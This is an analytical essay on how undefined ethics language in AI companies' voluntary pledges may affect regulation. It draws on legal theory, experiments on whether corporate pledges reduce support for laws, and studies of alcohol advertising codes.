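# How undefined ethics language in industry AI advocacy affects what rules get adopted

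## What undefined ethics language is and how it could change a rule

AI companies often tell governments that they will develop AI "responsibly", or that their systems are "safe" or "trustworthy". They use these words in testimony to legislatures, lobbying papers and joint statements with heads of government. In many cases the words are undefined, meaning that nobody has specified what would satisfy or breach them. Drinks companies were telling customers to "drink responsibly" long before AI firms adopted such language, but AI firms are using it while much of the law on their product is still unwritten.

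Lawmakers who hear such a promise may delay a bill, copy the promise into a statute, pass a law but let the company define the law's key word, or ignore the promise. Which of these happens, and whether the vague wording contributes, are empirical questions that are harder to answer than most writing on the subject suggests.

### From a slogan to a test

An invented company, Larch, promises, "We will deploy our models responsibly." A week after it releases a model, criminals use it to break into a hospital's network. Larch says it kept its promise because it tested the model internally for months, while a critic says the break-in shows that it didn't. Both know all the facts, but neither can show that the other is wrong because the promise lacks a decidable criterion, meaning a test that lets two informed outsiders with the same evidence agree on whether a company kept its promise. Larch can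 supply one by adding six things to the promise.

| Element | What Larch writes | The argument it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Larch, and any firm that sells access to a Larch model under contract, ..." | Whether a release through a cloud partner counts |
| Action | "... will set each new model 50 simulated network break-ins before anyone outside these firms can use it, ..." | What Larch has to do in place of acting "responsibly" |
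| Threshold | "... and will not release a model that succeeds in more than five." | Whether Larch may see a terrible result and release the model anyway |
| Evidence | "A named laboratory in which Larch has no stake will choose the break-ins, run them and publish the score ..." | Whether outsiders must take Larch's word for the result |
| Deadline | "... at least 14 days before release, for every model released after 1 March 2027." | Whether Larch can put off the first test until 2035 |
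| Consequence | "If Larch releases a model without a passing score, it will withdraw the model within 48 hours and forfeit $20 million held in escrow." | What a breach costs |

The promise is already decidable before the last row adds a consequence, since two outsiders could settle any dispute by looking up a score and a date. Political scientists have long treated a consequence as the mark of a real rule. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* sorts institutional statements into rules, which need an "or else", norms, which have a "must" but no penalty, and shared strategies, which have neither. Larch's original "we will" has no "must", so by that measure it falls short even of a norm.

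The rewriting also narrows the promise. "Responsibly" at least hinted at privacy, bias and fraud, but the new promise covers only network break-ins. A decidable promise can also be undemanding. Five successes out of 50 may be far too many, and Larch could have written 45. The same six questions apply to any promise in any industry, but they measure whether outsiders can tell that a company kept its promise, and that promise may be trivial.

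### Rules, standards and the missing judge

Promises like Larch's come in two main forms. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to act in a certain way when no law requires it. Self-regulation is broader, in that an industry writes and applies its own rules without legal penalties, usually through a trade body with a code and a complaints committee. Either can be precise or vague.

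Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive above 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, because the legislature fixed its content in advance. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a judge fixes its content afterwards, when applying it to a particular driver. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because each person must guess what a standard requires and each adjudicator must work it out afresh.

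In a simplified model of the trade-off, a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply, with *R* greater than *S* and *s* greater than *r*. Over *n* applications, the rule is cheaper when *R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, or equivalently when *n* > (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). If a rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 to apply, and a standard costs $100,000 and $10,000, the break-even point is 100 applications. Speeding happens constantly, so a numeric speed limit is cheaper than an open standard. An open standard is better for conduct that is rare, or that varies so much from case to case that a single rule would fit badly.

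Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, looks more like the rare and varied kind. Few companies build such models, each release differs from the last, and a threshold that seems sensible this year may not make sense next year. On Kaplow's reasoning, a legislature could properly require "reasonable care" without defining it further. But he also notes that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. Another concern is that companies know their own compliance costs better than any regulator does, and an open standard gives them room to exploit that.

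None of this rescues Larch's original promise, because a standard gets its content from whoever applies it. Courts decide what "reasonable speed" means, but there is usually no court to decide what a company's promise to be responsible means, so the promise stays undefined. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) assess international agreements on three separate dimensions: obligation (whether the commitment is legally binding), precision (whether it unambiguously defines the conduct required) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). A bare promise of responsibility is low on all three. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, is low on precision but high on the other two, and they regard that combination as a common and effective response to uncertainty. European competition law also began with imprecise treaty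 articles, and the courts and the Commission built a rich body of law on them.

### Four routes from wording to law

The best-known route is displacement, in which a voluntary measure reduces the demand for a law or the chance that one passes. Delacroix and Wagner (2021) argue in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* that the real purpose of corporate ethics boards and guidelines is political, and that they have done their job if they prevent legal regulation or shrink its scope. Good evidence of displacement would be a legislator who dropped or softened a bill and gave a company's promise as the reason, ideally in private papers as well as in a speech, since the promise could be a convenient excuse for a decision already made. A bill that moved at the same pace before and after the promise would count against displacement. Companies that made promises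 and also asked for regulation would be weaker evidence against it. Delacroix and Wagner record such requests from Facebook and Microsoft, although a company can ask for a law in the hope of shaping it.

Critics tend to overlook that a precise, well-enforced promise might displace a law more effectively than a vague one, because it gives lawmakers a better reason to wait. Proof that a promise displaced a law would therefore not prove that its vagueness was the cause. That would require comparing vague promises with precise ones.

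Conversion, by contrast, makes a voluntary promise legally enforceable through a statute, a regulator or a court. It is probably the easiest route to check, because the promise's content should reappear in a binding text and somebody should have the power to penalise a breach. Repeating or endorsing a promise in legislation is not enough. California adopted legislation "expressing support" for the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles from a 2017 conference. Delacroix and Wagner mention it as a possible form of soft law, but a statement of support gives no company a duty. Vagueness can be expected to hinder conversion wherever an enforcer has to prove that a company broke its promise. That expectation would be wrong if vague promises became enforceable as often as precise ones.

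Suppose instead that a statute orders Larch to "manage serious risks appropriately, as its published policy defines them". Larch now has a legal duty, but it also decides what that duty covers. This is delegated definition, in which a law imposes a duty but leaves the regulated companies or their trade body to define its key terms. Abbott and colleagues use "delegation" differently, to mean giving a third party the power to interpret. The statute's text will show whether it delegates definition to companies, but not whether doing so weakened the rule. Evidence of weakening would be a company definition laxer than one in an earlier draft or one proposed by a regulator, or a company loosening its definition after it became burdensome. The claim that the rule was weakened fails if an agency can reject a company's definition and does so, or if the companies settle on roughly what a regulator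 would have chosen.

The last route needs no delegation, because two parties can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, uses "sustainability" as an example. Almost everyone favours it, advocates of free trade and deregulation can claim to serve it, and the oil and gas industry promotes its own use of AI as sustainable. Delacroix and Wagner add that an apparent consensus on values always leaves somebody out, and that talk of ethics can hide the exclusion. A law built on such a consensus may pass quickly and leave the disagreement to guidance and enforcement, which fewer people follow. The clearest test is to give both sides the same concrete case before they sign. If Larch and a senator are asked about the hospital and answer alike, their agreement is real. A dispute over the word two years later is weaker evidence that they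 never agreed, because one party may have changed its mind.

### The ethics washing charge and the reply to it

Critics suspect some companies of "ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", where a company advertises environmental virtue it does not have. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that "ethics" had become the new industry self-regulation, an easy option for policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate. He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Whether the sharing had a legal basis can be determined, but the speaker preferred to talk about whether DeepMind was "an ethical company", which has no definite answer.

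Wagner also proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical commitment seriously. They include early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake, independent external oversight, a stable and justified list of standards, and a clear account of what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law. Wagner's criteria overlap with the six elements above mainly on evidence. They concern how a company arrives at its commitments more than what it commits to, and Larch could meet all of them without naming a date or a penalty.

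Munn makes the harshest version of the charge, calling AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated from the culture of the industry, and toothless. He argues that a company need not even look for a convenient code, because it can define "justice" or "beneficence" to fit products it has already decided on. He has some evidence that principles change little inside companies. In one experiment he cites, software developers and students explicitly told to consider their profession's code of ethics made decisions no different from those of a control group. In interviews at five companies working on AI, every participant acknowledged that ethics mattered, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. Another example is the advisory council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects, which had no power to veto them. Google dissolved it little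 more than a week later, after criticism of its membership and remit.

This is decent evidence that principles fail to change conduct, but much weaker evidence that they change law. Munn relies largely on other critics who share his view to support the claim that ethics talk delays regulation. His examples of companies outrunning regulators, Uber and Airbnb, did so by expanding fast, and ethical language played little part. Principles that don't affect engineers' work could also have no effect on legislation.

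Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but thinks the critics behind the backlash wrongly equate moral philosophy with ethics boards and self-governance schemes. She sees ethics as a mode of inquiry that helps people evaluate competing policies. That seems right, but the word "responsibly" lets everyone skip the partly moral argument that somebody has to have about whether Larch's limit should be five break-ins or none.

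A more direct reply defends the open wording itself. Some values have no single correct specification. If two groups of borrowers repay loans at different rates and nobody can predict repayment perfectly, a lender's risk scores cannot in general both imply the same chance of repayment in each group and produce equal error rates. A code that imposed one measure of fairness on every lender would be wrong in some cases, so it makes sense to agree on "fairness" and require each lender to choose a measure and publish it. Open wording also lets people cooperate before they have settled their differences. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from law. They propose that researchers worried about AI's present harms and researchers worried about its long-term dangers work together on selected policy projects while still disagreeing on broader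 questions.

The idea gives less support to undefined terms than it may seem to. The parties in Stix and Maas's proposal agree on a project but differ on the outlook behind it, whereas companies and governments that endorse "responsible AI" share a term but may not agree on any specific action.

Vague wording is sometimes tightened later. Abbott and colleagues describe how the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, written mostly in general and even hortatory language, was followed only two years later by the precise and elaborate Montreal Protocol. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and a binding covenant later spelled out concepts it had only sketched. But the level of legalization stayed roughly constant in the whaling regime, and it seems to have declined with the move from fixed to floating exchange rates. Because these cases were used to illustrate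 a set of categories, they can't show how often vague commitments harden. The ozone convention was also a binding treaty between states from the start, so it is a poor comparison for a company's press release.

### Why a weak law after a vague promise proves little

If a legislature passes a weak law, or none, after an industry makes a vague promise, the promise may not be the cause. An industry with the money to draft promises also has the money to lobby, and lobbying alone could produce both the promise and the weak law.

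Comparing countries where companies make vague promises with countries where they don't can be misleading. In a hypothetical group of 20 countries, ten have a powerful AI lobby and ten do not. Companies make vague promises in eight of the first ten and two of the second. The promises have no effect, and the chance of a weak law is 90% where the lobby is powerful and 30% where it is not. On average, 7.8 of the ten countries with promises will end up with weak laws, compared with 4.2 of the ten without. An observer who saw only this difference would wrongly conclude that vague promises nearly double the risk of a weak law.

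The error can also run in the other direction. Companies are most likely to make promises when a law already seems close, so promises may often come just before strong laws even if each promise weakened the law somewhat. Public attention also shifts for reasons unrelated to promises. An accident can push a legislature to act on a subject it had left to the industry for a decade, and a bill can fail after a few quiet years even if no company made a promise.

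Better evidence would show the promise being used before anyone knew the outcome, such as a lobbyist's letter that cites it against a particular clause, followed by a draft without that clause. Comparisons also help, especially between a vague promise and a precise one from the same industry facing the same legislature, because the lobby is the same in both cases, but such pairs are rare. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning promises at random and asking people whether they still want a law, but this measures opinion rather than votes in a legislature.

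## Experiments on whether voluntary pledges reduce support for regulation

Several teams have run randomised experiments on whether voluntary pledges displace support for regulation, nearly always using environmental pledges, and their results disagree. Much of the disagreement may be due to differences in whom they asked and how many firms had made the pledge. Both factors matter in the economic theory behind the experiments.

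### Why campaigners might settle for less than a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat a campaign for regulation much as economists treat a new competitor entering a market. People who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby, so an industry can deter them by doing just enough voluntarily that the law is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose a law would force an industry to make 10 units of effort, such as ten equal cuts in pollution. Campaigners value each unit at 1 and the resources a campaign uses at 3, and a campaign succeeds half the time. If the industry does nothing, a campaign is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, so they campaign. If the industry has already made *v* units of effort, the law would add only 10 − *v*, and a campaign is worth 0.5 × (10 − *v*) − 3. This falls to zero at *v* = 4, so they don't campaign, assuming that people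 who would only break even don't bother.

| Actual voluntary effort | Effort campaigners believe in | Value of a campaign, as they see it | Do they campaign? | Campaigners' expected net benefit | Firms' expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | No | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | No | 1 | 1 |

If a campaign fails, firms stay at their voluntary level, and if it succeeds they go up to 10 units. A voluntary programme of 2 units is the worst choice for firms, since they pay for it and still face the campaign. A programme of 4 units costs them less than fighting. The campaigners gain too, because they end up with 4 units instead of 2 and nobody spends anything on a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues note that, unlike in standard models of market entry, firms deter their opponents by making them better off. So displacing a law with a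 voluntary programme is not always bad for the people who wanted the law.

In the last row, campaigners believe the industry has done 4 units when it has done only 1. As before, they don't campaign, but they now get 1, less than the 2 they could have expected if the industry had promised nothing. If they had known the truth, they would have campaigned, with an expected net benefit of 2.5.

An undefined promise could produce this mistake, because a word like "responsible" doesn't specify an amount and the audience has to guess one. But if campaigners are suspicious and think it equally likely that the industry has done 4 units or 1, they expect 2.5 units. A campaign is then worth 0.5 × 7.5 − 3 = 0.75, so they go ahead even if the industry really did 4. An industry with a serious programme would then want outsiders to be able to check it. Whether vagueness helps a company avoid a law depends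 on how generously people read vague promises, which can't be determined from the theory alone.

If the law requires *L* units, a campaign costs *c* and it succeeds with probability *p*, the industry has to do *L* − *c*/*p* units to prevent the campaign. When *L* is 10 and *c* is 3, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.75 raises that amount from 4 to 6. If *p* is 0.3 or lower, the industry need do nothing, because a campaign would not be worth its cost anyway. Using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, Maxwell and colleagues found that a greater threat led firms to release less toxic chemical waste. This supports the theory's claim that firms act when threatened, but leaves open whether their action makes people less likely to campaign for regulation.

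Voluntary action may delay a law even when it doesn't prevent one permanently. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a later model that adds consumer boycotts and follows the players over time. The model implies that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

### Voters, activists and officials

The main experimental evidence that voluntary pledges reduce support for regulation comes from Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, reaching the activists through Audubon, the American bird conservation organisation. Participants considered voluntary environmental programmes that differed in how much firms would do and how many had joined. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter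 regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

The worked example helps explain the finding on participation. If ten equal firms each contribute 0.4 units, the total is 4 and the campaign ends, but if only five join, the total is 2 and campaigning is worthwhile again. A law also has an advantage over a partial programme because it binds the firms that stayed out.

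Full participation is hard to arrange, however, because protection from regulation benefits every firm in the industry, including those that contribute nothing. Each firm would therefore prefer to leave the effort to others. An industry that needs every firm to join will probably settle for a promise that its least willing member can accept. Vague wording is one way to make a promise acceptable, since a firm gives up very little by pledging to be "responsible". Vagueness might therefore displace laws indirectly, by bringing more companies into joint promises such as the White House agreement of September 2026. Malhotra and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

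Later work has weakened the claim about voters. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) describes two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 participants, in samples designed to represent the US population. ESG stands for "environmental, social and governance", a label for companies' efforts in those areas. The experiments used pledges that companies had actually made and the kinds of laws legislatures were debating.

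One experiment tested whether Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste affect public support for bills that would require refundable deposits on bottles. Some participants read about the pledges and others did not. Separately, participants learned that Coca-Cola supported a bill, learned that it opposed the bill, or got no information about its position. Both statements were true, since the company has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They made Coca-Cola look more moral and more credible, but did not make its position on the bill noticeably more persuasive. This counts against the view that a company can build a good reputation and then use it to lobby more effectively, at least when the lobbying is aimed at the public.

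Kim and colleagues designed the other experiment to make it easy for opinion to move. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have settled views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest displacement effects on that topic. Participants read material based on Walmart's own marketing, with support from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also saw arguments against regulation, so that they would feel free to oppose it. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, or a seventh of a standard deviation, when Kim and colleagues compared separate groups, and by about 5 points when they compared the same people's answers.

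The experimenters think two reactions nearly cancelled out. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose the rules, a belief associated with higher support for them. But these readers also thought somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with lower support. The experimenters did not assign these beliefs at random, so this explanation is plausible but less secure than the overall effect.

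Walmart is a single company, and Malhotra and colleagues had found the most displacement when a whole industry acted. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated that part of the earlier work, asking the same participants for their views under different conditions. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant result. The smaller group is worth examining because a pledge can't influence people who haven't noticed it. But testing a subset after finding nothing in the full sample raises the risk of a false positive, and the drop is very small even if it is real.

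The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. A single firm's pledge may slightly raise support for a law because it shows that a rule is practical but doesn't bind the rest of the industry, while an industry-wide pledge may slightly lower support by making the law look less necessary. Kim and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which commitments by individual firms moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives.

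Surveys may also be a weak test because people can state an opinion without giving anything up, whereas donating takes money. *Green Investing and Political Behavior (2026)* describes a preregistered experiment shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. The experimenters offered some people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, then measured their political donations and voting intentions. The offer did not reduce support for climate regulation and may have raised it a little, and a repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. However, the people in this experiment were doing something green themselves rather than hearing that a company had promised to.

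Kim and colleagues' replication, however, tested only the public, while the original study also covered activists and officials. Maxwell and colleagues' theory depends on how pledges affect those who would bear the cost of a campaign. An ordinary voter bears almost none of it, but an environmental organisation has to choose which campaigns to fund each year, and might well drop one if a voluntary programme has already achieved part of its aim. Kim and colleagues say their studies reveal little about whether pledges help firms that lobby regulators directly, or whether they persuade activists to press companies for changes instead of the legislature. The newer evidence on voters is better and points to an effect near zero. Malhotra and colleagues' results for activists and officials still stand but have not been replicated.

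### What happens when critics denounce a pledge

If people believe firms have made 4 units of effort when they have made only 1, a critic who exposes the gap should restart the campaign. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss people of voting age in late 2019. In the model behind the experiment, which resembles the worked example, demand for more regulation depends on how much good people think another law would do and how much they think further action would cost firms. The more they think firms are already doing, the less good they expect from a law and the higher they expect its cost to be. An accusation of greenwashing should reverse this by making people think firms are doing less.

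Kolcava randomly assigned people to read about either plastic packaging in shops or carbon emissions from imported cars. Within each topic, one group read a neutral text about a Swiss parliamentary procedure, another read about the industry's voluntary efforts, and a third read about those efforts and then read what looked like a magazine article attacking them. The packaging article argued that replacing plastic with paper makes no ecological sense and that shops were selling their customers a clear conscience.

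The attack changed what people thought of the companies but had little effect on their views on legislation. Compared with the neutral group, people who read the attack believed less strongly that the voluntary measures were effective, by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale (about 41% of a standard deviation). They were also more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' economic interest. Their support for compulsory reporting by firms and for a law drastically reducing the products in question did not differ significantly from the neutral group's. People who read both about the industry's efforts and the attack supported compulsory reporting slightly more than those who read only about the efforts, by 0.16 points, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

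People's prior views may partly explain this. Many respondents already favoured a law on disposable products, so the attack could not raise support much further. In the packaging case, the attack also made people see consumers as more responsible for the problem, which Kolcava suggests may have drawn some of their concern away from the government.

Among respondents on the left and those who cared most about the environment, reading about the industry's efforts lowered support for government intervention. The attack on those efforts did not raise their support above the level in the neutral group. Among respondents on the right and those less concerned about the environment, support tended to rise after either text. These comparisons are exploratory because Kolcava could not assign political views at random. But they fit the suspicion that pledges affect likely campaigners more than the average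 voter, and they suggest that exposing a weak pledge may only return these people's support to its earlier level.

The promise in Kolcava's packaging text was fairly precise. Retailers said they would cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, almost 5% of all plastic waste from Swiss households. An outsider with access to the right records could have checked whether they did. The critic complained that the promise would do little for the environment even if the retailers kept it. The experiment therefore shows how people react when somebody calls a promise worthless. They might react differently on learning that nobody can tell whether a company has kept its promise.

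### Evidence on AI, and the missing test of vagueness

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that shows people an AI company's voluntary pledge and measures whether they still want a law. Among recent related studies, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a preregistered US experiment with 2,142 participants, found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. So reassurance about AI can shift what people want from government. But these messages were about the technology's environmental effects, which readers may find more convincing than a company's promise about its own conduct.

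Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether they were national or international. Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but preferred government to firms by only about a quarter as much. Those in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For proposals on AI in the workplace, respondents overall had no clear preference between government and firms.

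Polls suggest a much stronger dislike of voluntary rules, at least in the United States. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred required review of AI to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute is an advocacy group, and it asked about each choice separately, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents weighed who was in charge against other features they might care about more. That difference in method probably explains much of the gap. It also suggests that many people would accept rules written by companies if the rules came with a convincing emphasis on safety, which is roughly what an AI company's pledge offers.

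Many Americans seem suspicious of such offers. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults said the rules AI companies propose are mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they are mainly designed to protect the public, and a third were unsure. But this suspicion does not necessarily lead people to support a law. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI, and Kolcava's respondents lost faith in companies' efforts but did not become much more supportive of legislation.

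None of these studies varies how clearly a company defines its promise. A direct test would have one group read nothing about the invented company Larch, a second read its original promise to deploy models "responsibly", and a third read the decidable version. If the vague promise lowered support for a law as much as the precise one did, companies would have little political reason to be precise. If only the precise promise lowered support, critics of vague language would be right that it is empty but wrong that it holds back regulation.

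The experiment would have to be large. Judging from Kim and colleagues' figures, answers on their 100-point scale had a standard deviation of about 21 points. With that spread, the experiment would need about 1,700 people in each group, or more than 5,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible with voters, since Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed almost three times as many. Legislators and their staff are much harder to recruit. With 200 of them in each group and the same spread of answers, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

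## Alcohol advertising codes and the word "responsible"

American drinks companies began promising to advertise responsibly soon after Prohibition ended in 1933. The distillers adopted a code in 1934, and the brewers made a similar commitment in 1937. Their trade bodies, the Distilled Spirits Council and the Beer Institute, still write these codes and revise them when they choose. The Wine Institute does the same for wine. Congress has never turned the codes into law. Because the advertisements are public, researchers have compared them with the codes to see what happens when people try to apply a word like "responsible".

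### Who decides what is responsible

The Distilled Spirits Council's *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2025) requires advertisements to portray drinks and drinkers "in a responsible manner". It gives examples of breaches, such as showing drinking games or people drinking before they drive, but the list is open-ended. Advertisements must also not appeal primarily to people under 21. Both this code and the Beer Institute's *2015 Beer Ad Code Brochure* (2015) define primary appeal as "special attractiveness" to minors, beyond the attraction an advertisement has for adults. This definition still requires judgement, since people who disagree about whether a cartoon bear appeals primarily to teenagers will also disagree about whether it is specially attractive to them. Other clauses need little judgement. The distillers' code bans billboards within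 500 feet of a school and requires models to be at least 25.

Small differences in wording can greatly change what a code prohibits. The distillers' code prohibits claims that people can attain success through drinking, while the brewers' code prohibits claims that people cannot succeed without beer, which hardly any advertiser would want to make. *Beer Institute Says Modelo Commercials with Athletes Don't Violate Its Advertising*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a case in which the brewers' review board cleared commercials that show an athlete toasting with beer after the medals have been awarded.

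Complaints about spirits advertisements go to a board of at least five of the Distilled Spirits Council's own directors or their designees. Outside advisers give an opinion only if the board can't reach a majority. Complaints about beer advertisements go first to the brewer. If the complainant is still dissatisfied, the complaint goes to a three-person board, whose members are described as independent of the brewing industry on the Beer Institute's *Code Compliance Review Board* page. Noel and Babor (2016), in *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?*, object that the industry appoints and pays such boards. The brewers' board also judges advertisements from the perspective of a reasonable adult, an odd standard for deciding what appeals to minors.

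Advertisers face little penalty for a breach. The distillers' board urges the advertiser to revise or withdraw the advertisement, and Noel and Babor found no case in any country of a penalty beyond removal. When the board ruled against a vodka brand called Emodka, partly because its packaging appealed primarily to minors, the importer agreed to stop importing it but planned to sell its remaining stock, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *DISCUS Gives Emodka Vodka a Thumbs Down*.

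The brewers' board upheld one of 14 complaints between 2006 and 2014. The distillers' board upheld 27 of 40 between 2008 and 2015, but about two-thirds of those complaints came from within the industry. *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, shows that since 2009 the distillers' board had found violations in three of eight complaints about members and ten of 12 about non-members. The board may have favoured members, or non-members may have known the code less well.

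### One set of advertisements, three scoring rules

The most informative test of the wording is *An Empirical Evaluation of the US Beer Institute's Self-Regulation Code*, by Babor, Xuan and colleagues (2013). They collected all 289 beer advertisements shown nationally during the US college basketball championships from 1999 to 2008. After setting aside 41 that showed no clear violation, they had 15 public health professionals rate each of the rest on 39 items. Most items were statements such as "This ad depicts the image of Santa Claus", which raters scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About a month later, the raters saw the group's average scores alongside their own and rated every advertisement again, a procedure meant to bring experts closer to agreement.

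The researchers then used three rules to decide from the ratings whether an advertisement broke a clause. Under the broadest, at least eight raters had to find some breach of the clause, even if they objected to different things. The second required at least eight raters to agree on the same item. The third used the group's average score, which generally had to reach 3.68.

Suppose five raters think an advertisement's music appeals primarily to minors and four others think its cartoon character does. The advertisement fails under the first rule because nine raters found a breach, but it passes under the second because neither objection has eight supporters. If eight raters instead give the cartoon a 4 and the other seven give it a 1, the advertisement fails under the second rule but passes under the third, because the average score is only 2.6.

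| Clause in the 1997 beer code | Eight raters, any objection | Eight raters, same objection | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any clause | 74% | 70% | 48% |
| Do not depict the act of drinking | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Do not make exaggerated product representations | 47% | 34% | 16% |
| Aim advertising at adults of legal age | 21% | 15% | 12% |
| Portray beer in a responsible manner | 18% | 15% | 13% |
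| Do not depict Santa Claus | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Either 74% or 48% of the advertisements broke the code, depending on how the researchers counted, so a critic and a brewer could accurately cite different figures from the same study. When the researchers left out technical clauses with little bearing on public health, the figures were 64% and 35%.

Vague wording can't explain the whole gap, because a stricter rule would reduce the number of violations counted under almost any code. The differences between clauses are more revealing. The violation rate for exaggerated representations fell by two-thirds from the first rule to the third, while the number of advertisements that broke the ban on showing excessive, irresponsible or illegal drinking fell only from 39 to 37. Babor and colleagues attribute such differences largely to ambiguity.

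The clause containing the word "responsible" was fairly stable, probably because the code listed specific things it ruled out, such as drunk driving and intoxication. The ban on depicting "the act of drinking" sounds much more factual, but its rate halved under the third rule. Read literally, the ban applies only when someone sips and swallows on screen, which rarely happens, but many viewers inferred drinking when they saw people holding open cans. A vague word can therefore come closer to having a decidable criterion than a concrete phrase does, if the rest of its clause is specific enough.

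The Beer Institute dropped its ban on depicting drinking when it revised its code in 2006. Under the broadest rule, the same advertisements had a violation rate of 74% when judged against the old code and 62% against the new one.

All the raters worked in public health or related fields, and a panel that included brewers or ordinary viewers might have found fewer violations. The second round of rating was designed to reduce disagreement, so people applying the code on their own would probably disagree more.

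Other studies have found an even wider range. *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) reviewed 19 studies that compared advertisements with a code, and every study found violations. Among studies that had not selected suspicious advertisements in advance, violation rates ranged from 12% to 86% for television and from 0% to 52% for magazines. Some of this variation reflects the medium. Three studies of American magazines found rates of 4% or less, while two studies of American television found rates as high as about 75%. But one study of television advertising in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain could not give an exact rate because the rules were not specific enough.

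Babor worked on both the beer study and this review, so the two are not independent. A newer review, *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*, found five studies of online compliance, including one in which 82% of a small sample of brands' Facebook advertisements broke at least one guideline. None of these rates shows whether the codes affect drinking, and *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of earlier reviews, found almost no usable evidence either way.

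### What "drink responsibly" asks people to do

The slogan "drink responsibly" is vaguer than the codes. *Defining strategies for promoting product through 'drink responsibly' messages in magazine ads* (Smith, Cukier and Jernigan, 2014) examined 1,795 advertisements for beer, spirits and sweetened "alcopops" in national US magazines from 2008 to 2010. A responsibility message appeared in 87% of them, but no message defined responsible drinking or suggested not drinking. Of the 197 different messages, 88% also promoted the product. An advertisement for Crown Royal whisky, quoted by the watchdog Truth in Advertising, read "Be a champion. Drink responsibly."

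The Distilled Spirits Council responded in Florida Bulldog (2014) that the messages remind consumers to drink in moderation. That is a reasonable aim, and Smith and colleagues analysed only the text of the advertisements, not their effect on how much people drank. But "moderation" doesn't specify an amount either. In a British experiment, *Viewing alcohol warning advertising reduces urges to drink in young adults*, many participants took "drink responsibly" to mean drinking within unspecified personal limits. In Uganda, *Corporate social responsibility, policy framing and strategic marketing* quotes an industry message that describes responsible drinking as "largely a subjective matter". If so, a heavy drinker and a public health official can both endorse the slogan without agreeing on how many drinks it allows.

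### Clauses with numbers in them

The American codes also contain a numerical rule, which allows a comparison between precise and vague promises made by the same companies. Advertisers may place an ad only where they expect a minimum share of the audience to be 21 or older. The FTC found poor compliance in 1999, when the minimum was 50%, and 99% compliance by 2003. The industry then raised the minimum to 70%, and 93.1% of placements met it in the first half of 2011. The FTC could calculate these figures from audience data without deciding what counted as "responsible".

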